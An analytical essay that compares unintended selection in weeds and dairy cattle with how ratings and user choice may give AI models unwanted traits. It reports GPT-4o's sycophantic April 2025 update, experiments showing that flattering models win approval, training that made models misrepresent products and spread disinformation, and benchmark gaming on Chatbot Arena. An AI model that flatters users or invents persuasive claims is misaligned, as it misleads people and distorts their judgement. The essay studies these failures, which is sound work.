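Asian farmers traditionally weeded their rice paddies by hand, removing the plants that stood out. Some barnyard grass, a common weed of rice fields, came to look like rice, which made it harder to find. Neither genetic correlation nor competition explains this change. Biologists call it Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov, who proposed that some weeds had adapted to early farmers' attempts to remove them. *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2019) investigates how it arose in barnyard grass. The DNA evidence indicates that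 hand weeding helped the weed as it spread from the Yangtze region about 1,000 years ago, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*.

The farmers weeded deliberately and wanted no barnyard grass at all, but they could pull up only the plants they recognised, so they were selecting on appearance. Suppose 1% of the weeds look so much like rice that a farmer misses 70% of them each season, while she misses 10% of the ordinary weeds. If seedlings always look like their parents, the lookalikes increase from 1% of the weeds to about 7% after one season, 33% after two and 78% after three. If she works harder and misses only 1% of the ordinary weeds, but still misses 70% of the lookalikes, the lookalikes make up 98% of the weeds after two seasons.

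Real mimicry presumably took much longer, because it required many small changes in the plant. The farmer still has fewer weeds each season than if she did nothing. But she removes a shrinking share of them, and weeding more carefully speeds up the change as long as she relies on the same visible signs.

Low fertility in Holsteins only accompanied the trait that farmers chose, whereas looking like rice allowed a weed to survive. Farmers therefore selected for the resemblance, even though they were trying to get rid of the plants that had it. The case doesn't quite fit Darwin's account of unconscious selection, in which people keep the individuals they value most, because these farmers valued none of the weeds they left. Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) quotes Fan Longjiang, one of the researchers, who calls it "unintentional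 selection similar to domestication".

McElroy's *Vavilovian Mimicry* lists three requirements for this kind of mimicry: a model, such as the crop; a mimic, the weed; and an operator that distinguishes between them. The operator may be a person, an animal or a machine. A machine that separates weed seeds from grain by size, for example, would favour weeds whose seeds are as large as the grain.

### What it takes to reverse a side effect

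Breeders can reply that a side effect need not last once somebody measures it and selects against it. The later history of the Holsteins supports this. In 1994, American breeders added a measure of how long cows remain productive to their national index, which combines several traits into one score so that strength in one can offset weakness in another. Less fertile cows tend to leave the herd sooner, and the decline in fertility slowed in the mid-1990s, according to Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*. In 2003, breeders added daughter pregnancy rate itself to the index.

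The largest improvement came after 2008, when breeders began to use genomic selection, which estimates an animal's genetic merit from its DNA. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016) found in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* that the genetic trend in fertility had changed from close to zero to large and favourable. Breeders no longer had to wait for a bull's daughters to grow up and give milk, so the average age of the fathers of new bulls fell from about seven years to less than two and a half. Yearly genetic gains became three to four times as large for fertility and other traits with low heritability. Gains in yield also increased, by 50 to 100%, so breeders did not have to give up milk to get more fertile cows.

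Part of the recovery farmers saw in their herds came from the hormone programmes many had started using to time insemination. This affects García-Ruiz and colleagues' conclusion less, because they tracked estimates of genetic merit as well as the cows' pregnancy records.

The reversal depended on measuring fertility well, which is difficult. *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)*, from CDCB, the council that publishes ratings of American dairy cattle, gives the trait a heritability of only 2.9%, so one cow's record is weak evidence about her genes. Breeders need records from many of a bull's daughters, or DNA from animals whose relatives have such records. The records also depend on farmers' decisions, since a farmer who deliberately waits before breeding a cow again makes her look less fertile than she is. The American formula assumed the same waiting period for every herd until 2026, when CDCB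 switched to periods that vary by herd. UW–Madison Extension's *Cow fertility in the post genomic era* describes even good pregnancy records as "still distant" from the cow's reproductive physiology. Breeders who select against a side effect are therefore using another approximate criterion.

The population must also contain animals that are good on both traits. A genetic correlation of 0.35 leaves plenty of them, but one close to 1 would leave hardly any. Spencer and colleagues describe a study that found 40 DNA variants associated with daughter pregnancy rate, 29 of which had no negative association with milk production. Breeders could select for those 29 without reducing yield.

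Breeders must then be willing to accept slower progress in the trait they originally wanted. *Efficiency of a Constrained Linear Genomic Selection Index* discusses indexes for plant breeding that limit how particular traits may change. In the invented dairy example, where the genetic correlation is 0.4, breeders could hold the calving interval constant by using such an index. If they knew every animal's genetic merit exactly, the share of the milk gain they would keep is

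$$\sqrt{1-r_g^2} = \sqrt{1-0.4^2} \approx 0.92$$

so they would lose about 8%. If they had only one record of each trait per animal, and the records were uncorrelated in the herd, they would have to penalise long intervals so heavily that they lost about 46%. Better measurement reduces the price of avoiding a side effect, which helps to explain why genomic selection made such a difference.

Breeders correct a side effect only if somebody decides that it matters. American breeders selected mainly for production for decades before they included fertility, while Norwegian breeders had included it since 1972, so waiting for DNA tests does not fully explain the American delay.

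Adding a trait to an index would not solve every problem of this kind. A poultry breeder who recorded each hen's egg output more accurately would choose the aggressive hens more reliably. She needs instead to record how the whole cage performs or how each hen affects the others. A rice farmer may know that her field contains lookalikes, but she can't select against them until she finds a trait that distinguishes them from rice. The weed may then evolve to match rice in that trait too, unless that trait is hard to change.

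Correcting one side effect can produce another. Genomic selection lets breeders identify the best young bulls early and use them widely, which makes the next generation more closely related. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* measures inbreeding in North American Holsteins by the share of an animal's DNA that lies in long stretches where its two copies are identical. The average rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016, while the cows' fertility was improving.

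## When do user choice and metrics give AI models unintended traits?

Dairy farmers who chose cows by their milk yield got less fertile cows. AI companies choose models by ratings, votes and sales, and they can get unwanted traits in a similar way even if engineers designed every candidate. This can happen when four conditions hold together:

1. Several variants compete.
2. People keep variants for their results, without inspecting the trait in question.
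3. The variants they keep shape the next round.
4. An unwanted trait helps a variant's score.

User choice and metrics can give AI models unintended traits only when there are competing models to choose between. An unintended trait may improve a model's score directly, or it may accompany something else that does, as in a correlated response. Developers who inspect the trait can reject it, however popular it is. If the winning model has no influence on later ones, its traits disappear when the company retires it.

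A slight preference among users can be enough to give a model an unintended trait. Suppose a company repeatedly makes two candidates from its current model, one slightly more flattering and one slightly less, asks 1,000 users which they prefer, and keeps the winner. If each user has a 55% chance of choosing the more flattering candidate, that candidate wins about 99.9% of the time. After ten rounds, the model has almost certainly become ten steps more flattering, although nearly half the users voted the other way each time. With only 100 users per round, the more flattering candidate would win about 82% of the time. Larger tests detect weak preferences more reliably, so they also lead the company to act on them more consistently.

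### How GPT-4o became more sycophantic

OpenAI published two accounts of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, on 29 April and 2 May. The update combined changes meant, among other things, to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a plain answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, users' approval scores them at 0.6 and 0.9, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two signals.

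| Weight on users' approval | Reward for the plain answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.675 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If two changes each add 25 percentage points to the weight on approval, the plain answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. Engineers who tested each change separately would miss the problem. With both changes in place, reinforcement learning makes flattery more common, much as the replicator equation describes.

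The A/B test did not reveal GPT-4o's sycophancy either, because users who enjoyed flattery would have improved the new model's results. OpenAI's staff had discussed this risk for some time, but their hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it. Some expert testers who had doubts were more worried about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. Fully restoring the earlier version took about another day. The sycophancy was clearly unintended, since OpenAI discourages it in its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave.

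The new version competed with the old one, and OpenAI kept it because of results that included no measure of sycophancy. Flattery probably improved those results. But the company soon went back to the old version, so the update is a poor example of a trait spreading from one model to its successors. It is a better example of selection among answers during training, if we count a rise in an answer's probability as reproduction.

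OpenAI's remedies address different conditions. It promised to test for sycophancy before a launch and to let behaviour problems block one, so that it would no longer choose models without checking for this trait. In its first account, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would change the score, and it should help if people eventually tire of flattery or regret advice that merely agreed with them. OpenAI also proposed letting volunteers try new models early. More volunteers would not solve the problem if they liked flattery too, unless OpenAI asked them about something other than whether they liked the model.

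### Customers bring a model back

Customers protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, and the model returned. Unlike in the April update, customers helped to keep one model in use alongside its replacement, and a trait they liked reached later models. Very few customers still used GPT-4o by the time OpenAI retired it in 2026, which suggests that a small group can influence later models far more than its share of use would indicate. A company may listen more to customers who complain or pay than to those who quietly switch.

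But OpenAI knew that customers wanted warmth, inspected the trait and deliberately built it into the successors. The version customers wanted back was not the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. Warmth differs from sycophancy, since a friendly adviser can still tell people they are wrong. The episode would count as unintended change if sycophancy had come back along with the warmth. To find out, someone would have to give GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 the same sycophancy test and check whether the warmer models scored worse.

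### Do people prefer a model that takes their side?

OpenAI only suspected that users' approval had encouraged flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested users' preference for flattery in experiments. They published an expanded version under the same title in the journal *Science* (2026).

The researchers first measured how often 11 models from several companies took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. Another test used statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Among replies that took a clear position, the models endorsed the act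 47% of the time on average. The GPT-4o version tested dated from November 2024, so the tendency was not confined to the update that OpenAI withdrew.

The expanded version reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four posts and read a reply that either supported or blamed them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

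The supportive model did better on the kind of measures that companies use. After the live conversations, people rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted it more. Yet they were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgement were larger when people only imagined the conflict. In participants' letters to the other person, half of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a critical one.

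The harm was probably hard for participants to notice. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the supportive model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. They also told some participants that an AI had written a reply and others that a person had written the same reply. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the supportive reply affected their judgement about equally in both groups. A company that relied on ratings would therefore see that people liked the supportive model, but not that it had made them less willing to apologise.

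The experiments compared a model that approved of the user with one that disapproved. They had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. People may dislike being told that they behaved unjustifiably even if they do not prefer flattery to balanced advice. The researchers also asked people whether they would return, but did not track whether they did. The results give good reason to think that taking the user's side can improve a model's ratings, but they do not show how much better a flattering model would do than a tactful and honest one, which is the comparison a company would more often face.

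### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, built a process that meets the first three conditions by design. Their training method worked as follows:

1. A model reads a product description, a politician's biography or a news article.
2. It writes two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post.
3. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini but with different personal histories, choose between the two versions.
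4. The researchers keep the version that most of the audience prefers and discard the other.
5. They train the model on the winners.

In a second method, the researchers also trained the model to predict the audience's reasons. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-4o check the messages for false or harmful content before and after training. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

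The trained models usually won more votes and usually produced more unwanted content. One advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article gave the number as at least 78. The table gives the results for the second method and keeps each training run's results together, because some of the paper's best-known figures pair a gain from one run with a harm from another.

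| Unwanted content | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Messages with the content before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
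| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking result is that Qwen's disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. This is a serious increase, but the check still found no disinformation in more than 95% of the posts. Llama's disinformation on social media fell even though its posts became more popular. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by characteristics such as age, education and income, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections again rose by almost a fifth on average. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval therefore did not reliably increase every kind of bad behaviour.

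It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the audience's choices. Qwen made about 40% more misleading sales claims after training but barely improved its chance of winning. Training a model on its own messages might make it less accurate regardless of which messages are used. El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones, so they could not separate this effect from that of choosing winners. Training another model on randomly picked messages would help. If that model invented as many facts, the audience's preferences would not be responsible. They could also check whether the winning messages contained more false claims than the losing ones, which the selection term of the Price equation measures.

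In one test, real people compared product descriptions from the trained and untrained versions of Llama and preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56%), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This is good evidence that the persuasive skill carried over from simulated customers to real ones, but the test does not show that false claims caused this preference. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish a seller for making things up, whereas their simulated customers mostly had only the pitch. A customer who pays for a silicone case and receives a plastic one may return it and leave a bad review.

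The experiment shows that choosing popular messages and training a model on them can make the model less honest, at least in some settings. It does not simulate companies driving each other out of business. During training, both competing messages came from the same model, and nobody lost customers when a message was not chosen.

### Meta's 27 candidates

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site had let some companies test several models in private and publish only the score of the one they released. From January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private models from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and ten from Google. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company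 whose models the site also ranks, and they began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

A company that tests many models can get a high score by luck. Suppose it enters 27 identical models, and random variation in the votes gives each score a typical error of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true level. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069. The gap was within the margin of error, but four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

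The researchers also simulated the advantage, but they report its size inconsistently. They give a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the advantage exists than of how large it is.

LMArena's operators reply in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that all companies may test several variants and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. They promised that if a company tested more than ten models at once, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes. This is a good answer to the problem of luck because a lucky model will usually get a lower score from new voters, just as the offspring of a ewe that grazed on unusually good land will not inherit all her advantage in wool.

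However, new votes cannot correct for an advantage that comes from a model's style. If a model wins because voters like long, cheerful answers, the next 2,000 voters will probably like them too. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison points out that companies have an incentive to game the ranking if they can test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on LMArena differed in style from the one it released to the public. LMArena called the entered version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version did much worse when LMArena tested it. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces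 a post in which a user reported that it ranked 32nd.

We do not know whether Meta chose its entry simply because it had the most votes, since Singh and colleagues could identify the private models but not see their scores. We also do not know whether the emoticons were a side effect, because Meta had deliberately tuned the model for conversation. There is little evidence that the winning style spread. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the scores came from a different model than the freely available one. People who downloaded and adapted Llama 4 were therefore not building on the version voters had liked.

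The Arena can also influence later models because companies receive some of the questions people ask there and can use them for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the proportion of Arena data used to train their models from zero to 70%, the models' success rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited. A ranking can thus pull models towards its voters' tastes even if no winning model has a successor. But this happens through training, and would happen even if every company had only one model.

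### Is a poor measure enough to explain this?

The obvious alternative to a Darwinian explanation is that developers optimised a poor measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If a developer trains a single model to maximise approval, and people approve of flattery, the model will become more flattering even if she never compares it with another. Gradient descent can produce this change without selection.

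This explanation fits much of the evidence. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their answers "to exploit quirks in the human evaluators", and OpenAI blamed its own reliance on short-term feedback. The explanation is also more useful to the developer, because she can act on it by improving the measure. Saying that the model underwent selection would add little if she controlled the whole process and could correct it by changing one reward signal.

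The two explanations are compatible, because selection by a poor measure is still selection. To say that a trait spread by selection, though, we need evidence that the models or companies with more of it were kept, copied or chosen more often than those with less. A rising average is not enough, as Nettle's simulated singers showed. Suppose two companies have half the users each, and one company's model flatters people in 20% of its answers while the other's does so in 40%. The average user gets flattery in 30% of answers. The average can rise to 32% in either of these ways:

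- One tenth of all users leave the less flattering model for the more flattering one, and neither model changes.
- Nobody switches, but both companies train on users' approval, and each model's rate of flattery rises by two percentage points.

Selection between companies explains the whole rise in the first case, while a poor measure explains it in the second, where neither company gains at the other's expense. Records of users switching between companies and of each model's behaviour would show which case had occurred.

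We could also look at what happens after a company corrects its measure. If the poor measure was the only problem, flattery should fall and stay low. If selection between companies matters, a company that makes its model more candid should lose users to more flattering rivals and may then come under pressure to reverse the change. Users might also leave for other reasons, such as the model becoming colder or slower when the company removes flattery, so it would be better to change only the flattery for a randomly chosen group of users and see how many leave.

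By this standard, the April update to GPT-4o does not need a Darwinian explanation beyond the training process itself. OpenAI corrected the problem by restoring an older model, and did not mention users leaving for a more flattering competitor in either of its accounts. Meta's private testing may well have involved selection among variants, but without evidence that the winner influenced later models, it is closer to sorting. In El and Zou's experiment, winning messages did shape the next model, but only messages competed, and one team of researchers controlled the whole process.

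The return of GPT-4o comes closest to selection among models, because customers kept it in use and its warmth carried over to later models. But OpenAI chose to pass on that warmth, and nobody has shown that an unwanted trait came with it. None of these cases shows that sycophancy spread through the industry because companies with flattering models took customers from competitors.

Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy is common among models from different companies. Selection between companies could have produced this pattern, but so could similar training methods, since several developers train on people's ratings and people tend to rate agreement highly. A new model can also acquire the habit from an older one when a developer trains it on the older model's answers. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how sycophantic each company's models were over time,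 how many users they gained or lost, and which other models had contributed to their training.

### Is sycophancy rising or falling?

The evidence does not show whether sycophancy rose or fell in 2026. *Science* published Cheng and colleagues' study in March 2026, but the researchers tested the 11 models between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper. Their results therefore show how common sycophancy was only in models from that period. El and Zou measured changes caused by their own training, not a trend among the models that companies sell.

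OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding tests of sycophancy to its launch process, which should make a repeat of the April update less likely. But customers asked for warmer models and got them, and the preference that Cheng and colleagues measured gives companies a commercial reason to tolerate some flattery. The balance between these pressures may differ between companies.

A trend would also depend on which kind of sycophancy researchers measured. Many earlier tests checked whether a model agreed with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A model can do well on these tests and still flatter people about their conduct. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, someone says, "I think I did something wrong", and the model replies that they did what was right for them. The reply contradicts the user's statement but is probably what they wanted to hear. If developers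 selected models only by their scores on factual agreement, they could reduce agreement with false statements without reducing this kind of flattery.

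## Is a trait's function what its maker intended or what kept it in use?

A chatbot that flatters its users may be doing what earned earlier versions high ratings, even though its developers consider the flattery a fault. The developers are judging the flattery by its intended function, the effect a designer or user means a thing to have. Someone who knew how ratings had shaped the model might judge the flattery by its selected function, the effect that explains why a trait persisted or spread. If a trait has a selected function but no intended one, the engineers' aims alone cannot explain why the model has it.

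### Functions that come from history

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. *Functional explanation* summarises the reason the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973: a thing's function is to do F if the thing is there because it does F, and F is a consequence of its being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, not because they thump. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate and thinks much of the later work refined that idea.

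The definition is too broad. Suppose a pebble in a stream props up a rock, and the rock stops the water from washing the pebble away. The pebble is there because it props up the rock, but we wouldn't call that its function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats another counterexample, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it.

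Later philosophers therefore required a particular kind of history. Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defends the view that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) summarises a broader definition she had published in 1984. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists partly because they did F. Hearts, words, customs and many manufactured goods have functions in this sense. The pebble and the leak do not, because they are not copies of earlier pebbles or leaks.

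Millikan's main argument for defining function by history is that a thing can fail to perform its function. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, yet pumping is still its function, because it descends from hearts that pumped. Theories based only on a thing's present capacities have trouble with this case. Robert Cummins identifies a thing's function with a capacity that contributes to what some larger system does. On his account, a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping, while clouds arguably have the function of making rain in the water cycle. Some things usually fail to perform their function, so pointing out that most hearts can pump doesn't solve the problem. Millikan's example is the mating display, which typically may not attract a mate even though that is its function.

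Millikan's account also implies that if molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump blood but have no function. Many people find this absurd, but Millikan accepts it. She is offering a theory of what functions are, as chemists offer a theory of what water is, and she doesn't think imaginary cases can refute such a theory. Critics had also objected that William Harvey discovered the heart's function without knowing about natural selection, so he could not have meant by "function" what the theory says. Millikan replies that she isn't analysing what people mean by the word. Neander thinks this concedes too much, and defends the selected-effects account as an analysis of the concept.

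The double has a realistic counterpart in AI. Two models might flatter people equally often, one because users' ratings rewarded flattery and the other because it imitates flattering text in its training data. If functions depend on history, the flattery may have the function of winning approval in the first model but not in the second, even though no test of the finished models' behaviour would show the difference.

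### Functions that come from plans

According to common sense, a manufactured object's function depends on people's intentions. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody made it for that. Houkes and Vermaas (2010) defend a version of this view in *Technical Functions*, but they think the simple version is too vague about whether every user can give an object a function or only the engineers who design it, and about which of their many wishes and beliefs count.

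Their answer relies on use plans. A use plan is a series of actions that achieves a goal and involves handling objects, such as putting water in a coffee pot and grounds in a filter to make a fresh cup of coffee. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, hold that a person can justifiably ascribe a function to an object, relative to a use plan, under these conditions:

1. She believes that the object has a certain capacity, and that the plan works partly because of it.
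2. She can justify these beliefs, for example by test results.
3. She has communicated the plan and her beliefs to other people, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer held these beliefs.

Plans can explain why transporting people is a function of a car and making noise isn't, although cars do both. They also allow one object to have several functions. Aspirin, for example, is a painkiller in a plan that calls for an occasional high dose and a blood thinner in one that calls for a low daily dose.

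Houkes and Vermaas allow for failure by distinguishing proper use from effective use. Proper use follows a plan that society recognises, typically because acknowledged designers drew it up. Effective use follows a plan that people can rationally expect to work. Because designers make mistakes, someone can, for example, follow the instructions for making coffee exactly and still not get any.

They also count more people as designers than we usually do. In their example, Alexander Graham Bell developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing, later engineers adapted it for general communication, and some parents used it to listen in on sleeping children. All of them count as designers because each made a new plan for using the telephone.

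But designers rarely work alone. A chapter of *Doing Things with Things* notes that they seek advice from users and makers, so anyone who bases functions on intention has to explain what it means for a group to intend something. This is especially hard for AI models. OpenAI's engineers may have meant each change in the April 2025 update to do something specific, without meaning the combination to do anything beyond making a better model.

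### Where intention and history disagree

Prototypes are the clearest problem for accounts that base function on history. Suppose an inventor builds a can opener that works on a new principle. Its function is to open cans, but no earlier copy has opened one. Houkes and Vermaas therefore require any theory of artefacts to assign novel artefacts the functions we intuitively think they have. They argue that theories based on reproduction alone fail to do this.

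Millikan replies that there is a second way to get a function, which she calls a derived proper function. If something has the function of bringing about a result, and normally does so by producing things of a certain kind, then its products have that function too. She argues that intentions have proper functions matching their contents, so an inventor's intention to open cans gives the device the function of opening cans, even if it never works. Her humorous example is Christopher Robin's train brake, described as "a very good brake" that "hasn't worked yet."

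This gets the prototype's function right, but it does so by letting the inventor's intention determine that function. Millikan and the defenders of intention then agree about the can opener but disagree about what gives an intention its content.

Beth Preston's 1998 paper *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?* distinguishes a thing's proper function, which comes from its history of reproduction, from its system function, which is the part it plays in a system now. A working prototype can have a system function immediately, but it gets a proper function only when people reproduce it for what it does. But as Houkes and Vermaas note in reporting her view, system functions give no way to tell a function from an accident.

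Houkes and Vermaas had listed four requirements for a theory of artefact functions, including that it should separate a few lasting proper functions from passing accidental ones. In *Of marigold beer* (2003), Preston also argues that theories based on intention fail this requirement. Somebody who stands on a chair to change a light bulb has a plan, good reason to think it will work, and perhaps a friend she has told about it, yet this is still an accidental use of the chair. Houkes and Vermaas can reasonably answer that society recognises sitting as the proper use of chairs. But a use often gains such recognition because people keep repeating it and makers keep producing things for it, which is the kind of history that Preston and Millikan emphasise.

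People may also keep a product for a use its maker never intended. Suppose a factory makes pipe cleaners for smokers, but eventually sells nearly all of them to parents for children's crafts. The factory stays open because the wires bend easily and hold their shape. If the owner doesn't know who buys them, their intended function is still cleaning pipes, but their selected function is being shaped into crafts. In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton rejects the view based on makers' intentions as fatally flawed and applies Millikan's model to artefacts instead.

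Houkes and Vermaas can account for the pipe cleaners by counting the parents as designers of a new use. They would have more trouble with a feature that nobody understands. If violin buyers favoured louder instruments, the selected function of the longer sound holes was to radiate more power, even if no maker or buyer had any belief about the holes' length. Without such beliefs, no use plan relies on that length.

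Some traits outlast their usefulness. To account for this, Paul Griffiths argued in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (1993) that an effect remains a trait's function only if it has contributed to success during the last evolutionarily significant period. This period is long enough for variants without the trait to have appeared and begun to spread if the trait had become useless. A kiwi's wings descend from wings used for flight, but flight is no longer their function because it has not helped kiwis for a very long time.

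The small extra pocket on jeans is a similar case. It was originally for a pocket watch, and manufacturers have had plenty of opportunities to drop it. If they copy it only from habit, it has lost its old function and gained no new one. If customers would reject jeans without it because they look wrong, its selected function is now to make jeans look right. We couldn't tell which is true from what the first maker intended.

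### A design bureau that discards prototypes

In *Organisms and Artifacts* (2004), Tim Lewens asks how far the comparison between evolution and design can go. He accepts that artefacts can change through selection, but he doubts that this alone makes an evolutionary model of technology very informative. We also need to know where the variants came from and why people preferred some of them.

An example shows why his caution is reasonable. Suppose a design bureau builds five can openers, three with curved handles and two with straight ones. The designer curved the handles because she thought they looked modern. Testers find that the curved handles slip less, so the bureau discards the straight ones, and the factory copies one of the remaining three. The curve's intended function is to look modern, but its selected function in the factory's copies is to improve grip, because those copies have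 curved handles as a result of the prototype's better grip.

The prototype's own handle does not have this selected function. It was curved before anyone tested it, so its performance in the test cannot explain why it exists. Discarding the rival prototypes affects the function of the handles on later copies, but not of the handle on the original.

If all five prototypes had steel blades, the explanation for the product's steel blade would be the designer's knowledge of metal and cans, not the bureau's choice among the prototypes. Selection and design would therefore explain different features of the same can opener.

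One could count the blade as a product of selection because its designer considered and rejected alternatives in her head. The French philosopher Edmond Goblot held a view of this sort more than a century ago. According to *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2020), he argued that functions are selected effects and that "selection" includes both natural selection and intelligent design.

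This makes the theory tidier, but it also makes nearly every intended function a selected one. The difference between what an engineer expects and what has worked is important in judging AI development, so I would keep "selected function" for effects that earlier versions actually had.

### Functions and goals in trained models

The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can give a feature a function, and Butlin applies this view to machine learning. Natural selection changes how common traits are in a population, while learning changes a single system. In both, feedback affects which features last, and a feature that lasts because of some effect has the function of producing that effect.

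One of his examples is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it assigned each picture a probability for every category, and an algorithm then used the correct answer to adjust the network's weights. Suppose pictures of pandas came to produce a particular pattern of activity inside the network. Training would preserve weights that turned this pattern into the answer "panda", because those weights made the network's answers more accurate. The pattern would then have the function of helping AlexNet to recognise pandas.

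A trained model's trait can have a selected function without Darwinian selection, as in AlexNet, which learned by gradient descent. Even if flattery persisted because users approved of it, that alone would not show that flattering models had outcompeted candid ones.

Training also resembles selection less closely than Butlin's description suggests. He writes that training preserves the combinations of weights that have the right effects, but gradient descent calculates each change before its effects are tested. A new adjustment is therefore more like a designer's prediction than a proven success. It acquires a history of success only as further training leaves it in place.

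Something can have a function without having a goal, as the heart does. Butlin argues that a system has goals only if it learned to produce its outputs because they affect its later inputs in ways that help it earn more reward. By this standard AlexNet has no goals, because its answer about one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. A system that learns to play a video game by reinforcement does have goals, since each move changes the situation it faces afterwards.

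Q-learning, one method of reinforcement learning, shows how this works. The system keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much total reward will follow if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error term:

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a chatbot asks a user to clarify a question. Asking brings no immediate reward, but it leads to a situation where the best answer has an estimated value of 1. If the current estimate for asking is 0.2 and the discount is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The estimate rises, so the chatbot becomes more likely to ask, even though the reward comes only later.

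Butlin concludes that language models trained only to predict text are not agents, because their predictions don't affect the text they are given next in training. He notes that developers sometimes then use reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by training it to give responses that human judges rated well. By his test, whether such training produces goals depends on what earns the reward.

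He denies, for instance, that a program learning which of several slot machines pays best is generally an agent, since playing one machine does not change the choice it faces next. A model that gets one rating for each answer, to prompts unrelated to each other, is similar if we treat the whole answer as one output. If we treat each word as an output, earlier words become part of the input for later ones, and the model may have the goal of completing a highly rated answer. In either case, the model does not have the goal of bringing the user back tomorrow, because to learn that it would need training that rewarded longer exchanges.

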